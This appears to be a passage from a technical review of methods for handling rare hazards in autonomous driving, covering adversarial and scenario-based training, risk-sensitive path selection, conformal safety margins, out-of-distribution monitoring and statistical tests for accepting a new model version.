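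With enough rounds, the theory guarantees that one of the networks stays within about uTε of the expert, where ε is now the lowest average error that a single network could achieve on everything collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has only one minimum. Deep networks don't satisfy this, so the guarantee is at best a guide for them.

The tail that DAgger collects depends on the model. A network that drifts to the right and one that brakes late reach different situations, so examples that help one may do little for the other. Retraining also changes where a network goes wrong, so engineers need to collect examples again after a major change.

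With DAgger, however, the expert labels a mattress on the road only if there is one on the routes driven, because the car's errors affect its position in the lane, not what is lying on the road. The method mainly repairs failures that begin in ordinary driving.

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) point out in *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks* that the expert also has to label large amounts of new data, and that a person may find it hard to name the right control action from a still image. In a simulator, a program that knows the exact position of everything can act as the expert. The General Motors team instead added noise to its expert's driving, so the data included some corrections without a labelling step. Such noise covers likely deviations in general, but it isn't matched to the mistakes of a particular network.

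### Scenario boosting

For hazards outside the car, engineers can start from failures that have already happened. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who argue that noise from ordinary driving slows the learning of rare cases, propose an objective called scenario boosting:

min over θ of max over s of E[ ℓ(F(x; θ), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from G(s).

Here s is a scenario that someone can describe in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) is a source of variations on it. The maximum picks the scenario with the highest average loss, and training then reduces that average.

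Averaging the loss within a scenario protects against the faulty labels that ruin maximum-loss training. Suppose one mislabelled clip has a loss of 5 and 49 similar clips have a loss of 0.1 each, so the scenario's average is about 0.2. A fallen-rider scenario with a loss of 1.2 in every variation ranks far above that scenario, even though none of its clips has a loss near 5. The objective resembles group DRO, but nobody has to list the classes beforehand, and G(s) can contain clips from outside the training set.

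Mobileye's Meteor agent, built on a model that reasons about images and text, searches for scenarios in an index of millions of hours of driving. Each clip in the index has a description of about 120 words, scores for properties such as visibility and rarity, and embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for similar scenes).

1. Meteor examines a failure of the current model and proposes a cause. In one of Mobileye's examples, the model seems to underrate a pedestrian whose head or legs are hidden.
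2. It writes search queries for the same weakness, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It ranks the clips it finds and selects the most informative ones.
4. It runs the model on them. If the loss is significantly worse than the average loss, Meteor accepts the failure as reproducible.
5. The accepted clips go into training, and the search starts again with the updated model.

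Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Genario, a generative tool that makes more examples when the index has too few. It recreates a failure as synthetic video and varies the light, weather, road layout and position of the obstacle. Mobileye leaves out "black swans", combinations of conditions so unusual that they are unlikely to recur. Leaving them out is sensible for training, but it does not reduce any harm these events cause.

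### What the reproducibility test can establish

The test separates a recurring weakness from a single odd frame, but it is weaker evidence that hidden legs cause the weakness. Ordinary driving dominates the average loss, so almost any set of clips with pedestrians at night might have a higher loss than average. To show that hidden legs are the cause, Meteor would need to compare these clips with clips of fully visible pedestrians at similar distances and in similar light.

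Selecting the most informative clips before running the test could also favour difficult ones and make acceptance more likely. Testing more hypotheses is likely to produce more false acceptances. At the usual 5% significance level, Meteor would accept about 50 of every 1,000 wrong explanations it tested. Adding useless clips to training may do little harm, but it uses some of the effort that boosting is meant to concentrate. Because Meteor starts from failures on the training set, it can miss a weakness if the model has memorised the few examples that would reveal it.

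Mobileye's two posts describe a plausible procedure and show examples of what it finds, but neither shows how much it helps, because neither gives error rates before and after boosting for the targeted scenarios or for ordinary driving. A useful result would compare those rates on real clips of a named scenario that the company had kept out of training, and in ordinary traffic.

### Learning from collisions

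Adversarial training creates hard situations through the behaviour of other road users. In an early version from 2021, Kuutti and colleagues trained a network to follow another vehicle on a simulated motorway. They first trained adversaries to drive the vehicle in front in ways that made the follower hit it. This produced more than 11,000 collisions, and the team kept the last second of each.

A collision recording shows what the car did wrong but not what it should have done. The network therefore learned two distributions of pedal actions, one from safe driving and one from collisions. An extra loss term pushed the safe distribution away from the unsafe one, so the collisions needed no expert labels.

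The team limited the speed and acceleration of the adversaries so that the follower could always have avoided the crash. To test each network, the team trained five new adversaries against it for up to 2,500 episodes each.

| Network | Collisions in 10 hours of ordinary driving | Shortest time gap in ordinary driving | Mean collisions per adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0 | 1.74 s | 800 |
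| Imitation with a distribution as output | 1 | 0.00 s | 63 |
| Both distributions, without the extra term | 2 | 0.00 s | 51 |
| Both distributions, with the extra term | 0 | 1.13 s | 0 |

The extra term removed the last 51 collisions, but most of the fall from 800 came from a change of network that didn't use the collision data. The final network resisted attack better than plain imitation did, but it came closer to the vehicle ahead in ordinary driving, with a shortest time gap of 1.13 seconds instead of 1.74.

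### ADV-0

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the driving model learns to handle it. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which keeps training the attacker along with the driving model. The attacker controls the path of another road user and is trained to lower the driving model's total reward. That reward covers progress as well as safety, so the attacker also finds ways to make the car stall or leave the road.

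A traffic model trained on recorded driving keeps the attacks realistic. In theory, the best attacker chooses a path Y with probability proportional to

p(Y) · exp(−J(Y)/τ),

where p(Y) is the probability that the traffic model gives the path, J(Y) is the driver's reward when it meets that path, and τ sets how far the attacker may depart from normal traffic. Suppose another car stays in its lane with a probability of 90%, leaving the driver a reward of 50, and cuts in with a probability of 10%, leaving 40. With τ = 5, the attacker cuts in 45% of the time, and with τ = 2, 94% of the time. A path that the traffic model considers impossible stays impossible.

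The attacker generates several paths and estimates the driver's reward for each one by comparing it with the driver's recent paths in the same scene. This takes much less computation than a full simulation and ranks the attacks in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Training then makes the attacker more likely to generate the more harmful path in each pair, with a penalty for moving away from the original traffic model.

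The experiments used scenes from Waymo's motion data in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The table gives crash rates averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms, each trained five times. CAT (closed-loop adversarial training) is an earlier method that mainly looks for collisions, and SAGE is another attack generator.

| Traffic in the test | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
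|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| Attacks from ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| Attacks from CAT | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Attacks from SAGE | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

ADV-0 reduced crashes under attacks it had not generated, which is good evidence that the driver learned more than how to handle one opponent. It also reduced crashes in recorded traffic by 24%, about as much as under its own attacks (23%). The benefit was therefore not specific to the tail, and may come partly from more varied training. The remaining 16% crash rate in recorded traffic is still far too high for a real car.

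In tests with reactive traffic on dangerous or unusual scenes selected from real logs, the near-miss rate was 90% after training on recorded traffic and 63% after training with ADV-0. The average shortest time to collision also rose from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds, which suggests that the drop in near misses was not just due to more collisions.

The study also proves a lower limit on the driver's reward in real traffic, which is less reassuring than it sounds:

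J_real ≥ J_attack − (√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)) · √D.

D measures how far the attacker's behaviour is from the traffic model's, V_max is the largest possible total reward, and γ is the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards. With a typical γ of 0.99 and a D of only 0.01, the formula subtracts 14 times the largest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. It also assumes the traffic model closely matches real traffic, so it doesn't cover a driver who does something that has zero probability under the model.

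### World models as adversaries

Many planners already contain a model of how other road users move. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses that model to generate attackers. The model normally builds each road user's path from a fixed list of small movements. Labelling one or two road users as attackers changes which movements they make but not the list itself, so an attacker can't jump sideways or make any other movement that isn't on the list.

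Training with two attackers requires measuring how much each one contributed to the planner's lower score. The program reruns the scene with one of them back in its normal role and compares the planner's scores. Suppose the planner scores 0.90 in normal traffic, 0.70 against attacker A, 0.85 against attacker B and 0.40 against both. B alone lowers the score by only 0.05, but adding B to A lowers it by another 0.30. This could happen if B blocks the planner's escape route from A.

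Nie and colleagues first train the attackers against a fixed planner, then train the planner against the fixed attackers. Training both at once took more than twice as much computation and failed in one of three runs. The planner's objective uses CVaR to give extra weight to the attack where the planner does worst compared with its original version, and it penalises any loss of performance in normal traffic. The scores below are out of 100 and come from closed-loop tests on nuPlan. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths in the hard scenes and react to the car in the random ones.

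| Version of the planner | Hard scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Plan-R1) | 77.45 | 90.04 |
| Full method | 80.05 | 90.71 |
| Without the CVaR weighting | 77.40 | 90.55 |
| Without protection for normal driving | 80.20 | 88.60 |

Without the CVaR weighting, the gain in hard scenes disappeared. Removing the protection for normal driving lowered the score in random scenes by 2.1 points but barely changed the score in hard scenes, so in this experiment protecting the centre did little harm to the tail.

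On the long-tail part of InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult interactions, the full method raised the score from 34.89 to 40.70. PDM-Closed, a planner based on hand-written rules, scored 45.93 without adversarial training. In hard scenes with normal simulated traffic, the new planner's collision score (higher is safer) rose from 89.2 to 93.4, but its progress score fell from 87.9 to 83.6.

Nie and colleagues chose attacks of medium strength because stronger ones were less realistic and came with more signs of collisions among the other vehicles. They also warn that adversarial scenarios can create false confidence about situations the tests don't cover.

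### The order of training scenarios

If attacks become too frequent or too extreme, training may prepare the car for the wrong traffic. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which seek out collisions or risk may bias training towards worst cases. It proposes judging each mixture of scenarios by how well the model drives after training on it.

The search has 12 rounds. In each round, ten copies of a driving model train on mixtures that vary in traffic density, speed, following distance and road shape. The mixtures and learned skills of the best-performing copies carry over to the next round. The team derived a fixed six-stage schedule from the successful mixtures.

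1. Dense traffic with short following distances
2. Smooth, well-spaced traffic
3. Fast, dense traffic with abrupt movements
4. Sparse traffic on roads with more complex edges
5. Slow traffic with large safety margins
6. Calm, stable traffic

Traffic is most demanding in the middle of training and calm in the last two stages. This differs from a curriculum that gets steadily harder and from adversarial training that continually searches for dangerous cases. The table shows the means of five training runs per method in MetaDrive. All methods used the same number of training steps and the same 400 source scenes from Waymo, and were tested on 100 other Waymo scenes and 83 from nuScenes.

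| Training | Waymo: success | Waymo: collisions | nuScenes: success | nuScenes: collisions | nuScenes: off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 79.6% | 18.2% | 65.5% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Easy to hard | 81.0% | 15.2% | 66.5% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| CAT | 81.6% | 16.2% | 66.5% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Six-stage schedule | 85.4% | 13.2% | 69.2% | 21.9% | 5.3% |

The schedule did best on the Waymo scenes. On nuScenes, its main advantage was that the car left the road less often. CAT had slightly fewer collisions there, a difference of fewer than two scenes out of 83.

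These results don't show that the order matters. The schedule changes both the mixture of scenarios and their order, and neither ablation (a test with one part removed) keeps the same scenarios and shuffles the stages. The search also used ten times as many training steps as a single run of the schedule and chose mixtures partly by their results on 50 other nuScenes scenes. The competing methods had no comparable search.

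The objection about worst cases has some support. ADV-0 worked less well when its attacker always chose the most harmful path, and Nie and colleagues' planner drove worse in random scenes when its training didn't protect normal driving. But in both studies that included CAT, training with it led to fewer collisions than training on recorded traffic, even in the ordinary tests, so moderate adversarial training can help in the centre too. Ye and colleagues didn't test against attacks, so we can't tell from their results whether a schedule that ends with calm traffic loses some of the protection that CAT provides.

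### How generated data mislead

A network trained on generated images can learn to rely on traces of the generator instead of the hazard itself. Suppose Genario produced 10,000 clips of debris and no clips of empty roads. If its video had slightly smoother surfaces than real video, the network could learn to brake for smooth surfaces. It would do very well on new generated clips but might not brake for a real mattress on the road. Adding generated clips of empty roads removes this shortcut, because smoothness then no longer predicts debris. A test on real debris clips from outside the training set shows whether what the network learned carries over to real video.

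ADV-0 avoids this problem by working with objects and their paths instead of camera images, so it can't be used to test whether a camera would have detected the attacking car in time. Its developers say that extending it to images may require simulators that can render realistic views and pass training signals back through them.

Other road users may also behave in ways that are physically impossible or that make a crash unavoidable. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and another vehicle cuts in 6 m ahead at 10 m/s. To avoid a collision by braking alone, the car would have to slow down at 8.3 m/s² with no reaction time, which is more than the 7 m/s² it managed in the earlier pedestrian example. If it also can't swerve, the crash is no measure of the model's quality, and training on many such scenes may teach the model to leave very large gaps everywhere. Engineers can test each scene with a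 planner that knows the attack in advance, and remove the scenes in which the planner also crashes. Limits on speed and acceleration, like those on the vehicle ahead in the 2021 study, don't alone exclude a vehicle that cuts in too close.

Finally, a gain may appear only in the simulator that produced the training data. The ADV-0 and schedule studies both trained and tested in MetaDrive, so a model could benefit from the way that simulator moves vehicles or counts collisions. Scenes from nuScenes add new roads and traffic but run in the same simulator. Testing one set of weights in several simulators is stricter but uncommon. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), fully open driving models have so far either used a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each. KE:SAI evaluated its own camera-based model on six benchmarks.

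Even six simulators can share an error, such as making other drivers react too quickly or tyres always grip. None of the adversarial or scheduling experiments described here tested the trained model in a real car. Before relying on the gains from these experiments, engineers would need to repeat some of the staged situations on a test track, with a soft dummy car making the cut-in, and compare the vehicle's braking and steering with the simulator's predictions.

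## Limiting the harm of remaining errors while the vehicle drives

No training method removes every tail error, so engineers also give the vehicle ways to limit the harm while it drives. It can choose paths whose outcomes are tolerable even when other road users behave badly, keep a margin based on past errors, and slow down or stop when a situation looks unfamiliar. All of these make the car more cautious, and much of the downside of that caution comes in ordinary driving.

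### Choosing a path by its worst futures

Many planners generate a set of candidate paths and drive the one with the highest score. A single score per path can hide a small chance of disaster. A risk-sensitive planner instead predicts several futures, scores each path in every one of them, and ranks the paths by

J = mean − λ · (mean − mean of the worst share),

where λ sets how much bad outcomes count. The mean of the worst share is CVaR again, here taken over the lowest scores.

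Suppose a car is behind a cyclist and the planner predicts ten equally likely futures. Overtaking now scores 0.95 in nine of them and 0.10 in the tenth, where the cyclist swerves round a pothole. Waiting scores 0.82 in all ten.

| Path | Mean | Mean of the worst 20% | J with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 0.865 | 0.525 | 0.695 |
| Wait | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.820 |

Overtaking has the better mean but is not selected. It would be selected if λ were below about 0.13. If λ is too high, the car may wait behind every cyclist, because a swerve is nearly always possible.

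*RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of ranking to DrivoR, a camera-based planner, without changing its perception or path generator. For each scene, a network produces four codes, each representing a possible future for the traffic. The program follows each of 64 candidate paths under each code and estimates the outcome. Another network converts the results into ten quantiles of the path's score. The ranking uses the worst 20% with λ = 0.5 and subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation across the four futures.

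The table gives results out of 100. HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator built from reconstructed real scenes.

| Test | Measure | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | PDM score | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| NAVSIM | Collision avoidance | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| NAVSIM | Progress | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| NAVSIM, hard two-stage version | Extended PDM score | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| HUGSIM, all scenes | Driving score | 35.7 | 39.5 |
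| HUGSIM, extreme scenes | Driving score | 32.5 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM, easy scenes | Share of route completed | 80.9 | 76.5 |

On NAVSIM, the points lost to collisions fell by about half, while progress fell slightly. The drop in progress was larger in HUGSIM's easy scenes, where route completion fell by 4.4 points, even though the average over all HUGSIM scenes rose slightly, from 49.8 to 50.1.

The risk penalty accounts for little of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues started from a simplified DrivoR, which scored 91.9 on NAVSIM and 45.6 on the hard version, and added their components one at a time. Predicting the consequences of each path raised the scores to 93.5 and 49.2, and estimating quantiles raised them to 93.9 and 50.6. The risk-sensitive ranking then added 0.3 and 0.7 points, about an eighth of the total gain. These scores have no error bars, so 0.3 points could be ordinary variation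 between training runs. Training also requires a target score for every path in every predicted future, but a recording shows only one future. Zhao and colleagues assume that the other targets exist and don't explain where they come from.

A second planner gives mixed evidence. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that samples ten futures and penalises the worst tenth of the safety violations, which with ten samples is only the worst one. In closed-loop tests on 100 scenes from Waymo's data, it finished 96% without colliding or leaving the route, against 67% for the best competitor. On Argoverse 2, it managed 92%, against 93% for the same competitor. None of the ablations removes only the penalty, so the penalty's share of the Waymo gain is unknown. Sampling more futures didn't reliably help. The open-loop collision rate rose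 from 0.96% with ten futures to 1.30% with 20.

### Hazards missing from the predicted futures

These methods use the worst fifth of the futures predicted for one situation, which is different from the tail of rare situations. Even routine overtaking has a worst fifth, and a rare hazard may be missing from every future the model predicts. If the perception module classifies a fallen rider as a patch of tar, driving straight on scores well in every predicted future and the penalty is zero.

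Random sampling can also miss hazards to which the predictor assigns a low probability. If it assigns a 1% chance to a pedestrian stepping into the road, ten independent samples have about a 90% chance of missing that event. Including it at least once with 95% probability takes about 300 samples. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their sampled futures lack variety in some scenes.

Engineers can directly estimate the extremes of known kinds of behaviour. *On Learning the Tail Quantiles of Driving Behavior Distributions* (Tee, De Candido and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that has to brake for traffic ahead while another car follows close behind. If the planner assumes an average follower, it may brake too hard for an inattentive one. If it assumes the physical worst case, in which the follower accelerates, it has no safe option. The planner needs to assume the worst realistic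 response, such as the 99% quantile of the follower's acceleration.

A network can learn this quantile with the pinball loss,

ℓ = max( α(a − â), (α − 1)(a − â) ),

where a is the driver's actual acceleration, â is the network's estimate and α is the quantile level. With α = 0.99, an estimate that is too low costs 99 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is therefore lowest when 99% of the accelerations lie below the estimate.

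Compared with a model that assumes normally distributed accelerations, this method's pinball loss on drone recordings of German motorways was 2% lower at the median, 3% lower at the 99% quantile and 14% lower at the 99.9% quantile. Tee and colleagues concentrate on the 99% level because data become too sparse beyond it. Even at that level, if a fleet's cars brake hard in front of a follower 1,000 times, about ten followers will respond worse than the estimate.

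In longer predictions, however, a simulated driver who accelerates at the 99% quantile at every step soon becomes far more aggressive than a one-in-a-hundred aggressive driver. Planning for that simulated driver could make the car too cautious, and Tee and colleagues have no exact formula to correct for this.

### A margin from past errors

Conformal calibration uses a model's errors on held-out recordings to set a margin that is large enough for a stated share of new cases, called the coverage.

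1. Train the model, and set aside n further examples that it has not seen.
2. Compute the error on each of these examples and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a tolerable share of misses, α, and take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use that error as the margin for new predictions.

With 99 held-out errors and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the model estimates the distance to the car ahead and the margin is 1.2 m, the true distance will be within 1.2 m of the estimate at least 90% of the time. This is because a new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the margin will be large. However, the new cases must come from the same mix of situations as the held-out ones.

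*Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2025), first released in 2024, is an early application of the method in the CARLA simulator. Three networks estimate the gap to the car ahead from two cameras, together with a standard deviation σ that grows when their estimates are uncertain or differ. The program divides each of 10,000 held-out errors by its σ before sorting them, so the margin is wider for uncertain images. The controller looks for accelerations that keep the whole interval beyond a 10 m safety distance for three seconds. If the full margin doesn't fit, it uses a smaller one with a lower probability of safety. If even the estimate without a margin violates the safety distance, the car brakes as hard as it can.

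The networks trained only on clear noon images with one model of car ahead. The intervals widened in heavy rain and at night, as they should, but the guarantee doesn't cover conditions unlike those in the calibration images. A network that made a wrong estimate with high confidence in the rain would still produce a narrow interval. The guarantee is also weaker for the whole plan, at 80% when coverage per image is 90%, because the plan depends on two successive images and either estimate may be wrong.

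### Good average coverage, poor coverage of a rare class

The promised coverage is an average over all situations. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 situations are ordinary and 100 are rare.

| Class | Situations | Margin large enough | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 8,980 | 90.7% |
| Rare | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

The margin covers 90% of situations overall, as promised, but is too small in four out of five rare ones. It could be too small in all 100 rare situations and still reach 90% if it covered 20 more ordinary ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports a real case with skin images, where the overall guarantee held but coverage of melanoma fell short.

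Engineers can calibrate a class separately if it has enough examples. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the minimum for coverage of 1 − α as 1/α − 1 examples, or 9 for 90% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer, the margin is infinite. The 30 debris examples from the earlier reweighting calculation would support at most 96.8% coverage, with the largest of the 30 errors as the margin. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) found only moderate gains from class-wise calibration and attributes this partly to the shortage of examples in some classes.

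Separate calibration can also produce many false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calibrated the confidence threshold of a standard object detector so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. On photographs of traffic in bad weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold. With separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4%, but made 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

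The problem was much worse at night, when a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects. Bringing the miss rate back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. Later software can filter out some of these, but a planner could hardly work with so many. The car also has to select the right threshold for the conditions, and the team's camera-based weather estimators couldn't isolate fog.

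Taylor and colleagues propose specifying directly how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If one missed object is as bad as λ false alarms, and a detected box has a probability p of being real, dropping the box has an expected loss of λp and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The detector should therefore keep every box with p ≥ 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, it keeps boxes that are at least 10% likely to be real. This rule makes the trade-off explicit, but it doesn't yet guarantee a miss rate for each condition.

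### Certifying the clearance of a chosen path

A margin for each detected object doesn't directly show how close the chosen path will come to other road users. In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) calibrated the whole procedure of predicting traffic and choosing a path. They used 300 driving sessions from nuPlan, half for calibration and half for testing. For each chosen path, they compared the predicted clearance (the smallest gap to any road user over four seconds) with the clearance the path would have had in the recorded traffic.

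The correction is roughly the 90% quantile of the amounts by which the predictions were too high. The program subtracts this correction from the predicted clearance of a new path and certifies the path if the result is not negative. A certificate is false if the path would have overlapped another road user.

| Clearance predicted from | Correction | Sessions where the corrected clearance held | Paths certified | False certificates |
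|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted future | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
| Worst 30% of sampled futures | 0.03 m | 96.0% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Worst 10% of sampled futures | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |

Predictions based on the worst futures are already cautious, so they need almost no correction and the program can certify more paths. False certificates rose from one to three in 150 test sessions, but these counts are too small to establish a real difference. Both rates are well below the 10% of sessions that the guarantee allows, though a 10% limit is far too weak for a car on public roads.

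Cities also differ in ways the average doesn't show. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately with one predicted future, the correction was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore, where a few large errors among 50 sessions determined the result. The pooled correction of 1.43 m may therefore be too small for Singapore and larger than necessary for Pittsburgh. When they used the worst 10% of futures, the cities' corrections ranged only from 0.02 to 0.24 m.

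Chang and Ahmed state that their guarantee doesn't hold separately for each city or scenario class and doesn't cover closed-loop driving. They tried an uncalibrated version of the rule in 50 closed-loop scenarios. It kept the planner's original path in 93.2% of planning steps and made no clear difference to clearance.

### Noticing unfamiliar situations

Calibrated margins are least reliable when traffic differs from the held-out recordings, so the vehicle also needs a way to detect such a change. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor the errors of a model that predicts other road users' paths. The vehicle can compute these errors without human labels because it observes the paths those road users take over the next few seconds.

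Errors rise and fall in familiar traffic too, for instance when a steady flow turns into dense merging. The monitor therefore learns the usual pattern of successive errors. For each new block of errors, it measures the distance D from that pattern and updates a running total,

W ← max(0, W + D − ζ),

where ζ is the deviation it tolerates per block. The alarm goes off when W exceeds a threshold. One odd block has little lasting effect, while a persistent change adds up. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but real alarms later.

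With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases, the monitor also raised false alarms on 24% of ordinary samples from motorways, 31% from mixed city traffic and 39% from unstructured city traffic. The best earlier method had false alarm rates of 36%, 43% and 51%, and methods that use only single moments had rates of 57% to 78%. The monitor can react only after predictions have started to go wrong. It may not react at all to a stationary object such as a mattress, because the path of a still object is easy to predict.

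### Fallbacks and false alarms

After an alarm, the car can slow down, leave a larger gap, pull over or stop. Even mild slowing can prevent a crash. In the earlier pedestrian example, a car at 50 km/h that detected the pedestrian 0.8 seconds late hit them at about 35 km/h. If an alarm had already slowed it to 40 km/h, it would have stopped 1.7 m short despite the same delay.

The difficulty is that the car would often slow down unnecessarily. Suppose that 300 of a million situations are unfamiliar and that the monitor catches 95% of them, or 285. False alarms come from the 999,700 familiar situations.

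| False-alarm rate in ordinary situations | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 239,928 | 285 | 0.12% |
| 1% | 9,997 | 285 | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 285 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 285 | 74% |

At 24%, the best rate that Guo and Su report, only about one alarm in 840 is real. The lower rows of the table overstate the share of real alarms, because a threshold strict enough to give so few false alarms would also miss more unfamiliar situations.

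Whether a fallback is worthwhile depends on how much harm each false alarm does. In the earlier invented example, the car fails in one rare situation in 100, each failure does 10 units of harm, and each needless hard braking does 0.1. The 300 rare situations cause 30 units of harm in total. With 95% detection, a fallback that always works prevents 28.5 of them. If every alarm triggers hard braking, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about 0.03% for the fallback to do more good than harm. If the car only slows gently, doing 0.001 units of harm each time, the limit is about 3%. It therefore makes sense to respond mildly to weak alarms and reserve hard braking for strong evidence.

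*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can also lead a system's human supervisors to ignore alerts, including real ones.

An early and correct alarm doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that switches to a fallback controller when the car may no longer be able to complete its task. In all 30 failures in its analysis, the fallback had switched on but couldn't recover, and in nine of them detection had also been late or absent. Dense traffic was one cause, since it leaves the controller little room to act. Stopping can also be unsafe, because a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it.

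## Checking that an improvement is real

A new version of a driving model can score better than the old one by luck, or because its errors have moved to situations the test leaves out. An acceptance test sets conditions that the new version must meet before it replaces the old one. For rare scenario classes, the main obstacle is often the number of cases this test needs.

### Comparing two versions

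A sound comparison follows a fixed order.

1. Engineers write down the scenario classes, the highest tolerable failure rate in each, and the largest deterioration they will accept in ordinary driving.
2. They run the old and new versions on the same cases, none of which appeared in training.
3. They check that the new version is better in the classes it was meant to improve, and that ordinary driving stays within the agreed margin.
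4. They demand stronger evidence if they are making many comparisons.
5. They repeat the comparison in closed-loop simulation, then release the new version to part of the fleet and compare again.

Engineers should choose the classes before they see any results. Otherwise, they can pick a grouping that makes the new version look good. If the new version handles boxes better and floods worse, the class "boxes in the lane" will show an improvement, but the class "debris" may not.

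A small test is much more informative when both versions drive the same cases. Suppose both drive the same 500 debris cases. The old version fails in 40 and the new one in 25, with this overlap.

| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 20 | 20 |
| Old version passes | 5 | 455 |

In 475 cases the versions had the same result, so those cases don't show which is better. In the other 25, the new version passed 20 and failed 5. If the versions were equally good, each of these 25 cases would be like a coin toss, and the new version would win at least 20 of them about 0.2% of the time. If the versions had been tested on separate sets of 500 cases, with the same totals, that probability would be about 2.7%. The five new failures are worth examining one by one, since they may have a common cause.

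### A margin for ordinary driving

For the centre, engineers need evidence that driving has not become much worse. They usually get it from a non-inferiority test, in which they calculate the largest deterioration compatible with the data and accept the new version only if that deterioration is within the allowed margin. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small enough test rarely finds a significant difference.

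Suppose the old version brakes hard for no reason once in 10,000 ordinary situations, and the team will accept an increase of at most 10% in the new version. If the two versions are equally good, each has to drive about 12 million situations for the team to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that any increase is within that limit. If the team accepts an increase of up to 50%, about 500,000 situations each are enough. These figures assume that the versions drive different situations. Fewer are needed if both drive the same situations and tend to fail in the same ones.

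The 50% margin may be too generous. In the earlier invented example, when the car failed in the rare class only 1 in 100,000 times, a 16% increase in ordinary failures cancelled the benefit of halving the rare-class failure rate. A test with a 50% margin could therefore pass a version that does more harm overall.

### Many classes and many versions

With eleven scenario classes and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a new version that is no better than the old one has a 43% chance of appearing better in at least one class, if the results are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of classes, which lowers the false-alarm rate for each class to about 0.45%.

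Engineers need this correction when success in any one class would count as an improvement, but not when the new version must meet a safety limit in every class. In that case, a version that exceeds the limit in one class already has at most a 5% chance of passing that class's test. However, good versions will often fail, because a version with a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 31% chance of passing all eleven.

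The risk of a false pass rises again when a team keeps testing new versions, as it does with repeated submissions to a public test set. If a team tests twenty unacceptable versions and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

In closed-loop simulation, running one scenario 100 times with small random changes gives a good estimate for that scenario, but counting those runs as 100 different scenarios overstates the evidence. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles on the road each week, more than people could review, so the company uses an "AI critic", a program that looks for undesirable driving. The critic can miss failures, so engineers would need to check a random sample of the drives it didn't flag.

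### What zero failures show

If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. For small p, that gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3%.

The rule helps judge the General Motors result, in which fine-tuning on the worst tenth of the losses reduced collisions from 0.83 per 100 miles to zero. Glassner and colleagues write that the final network covered "the same distance" as the previous one. They also report over ten hours without a collision, or about 480 miles at an average of 48 mph.

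Suppose each version drove 480 miles, and the old one had four collisions (0.83 per 100 miles) while the new one had none. If both versions were equally good and had four collisions between them, the old version would have all four one time in 16, or about 6%. Treating 0.83 as the exact rate gives only a 2% chance of seeing no collisions in 480 miles, but this overstates the evidence for an improvement because the rate is itself an estimate.

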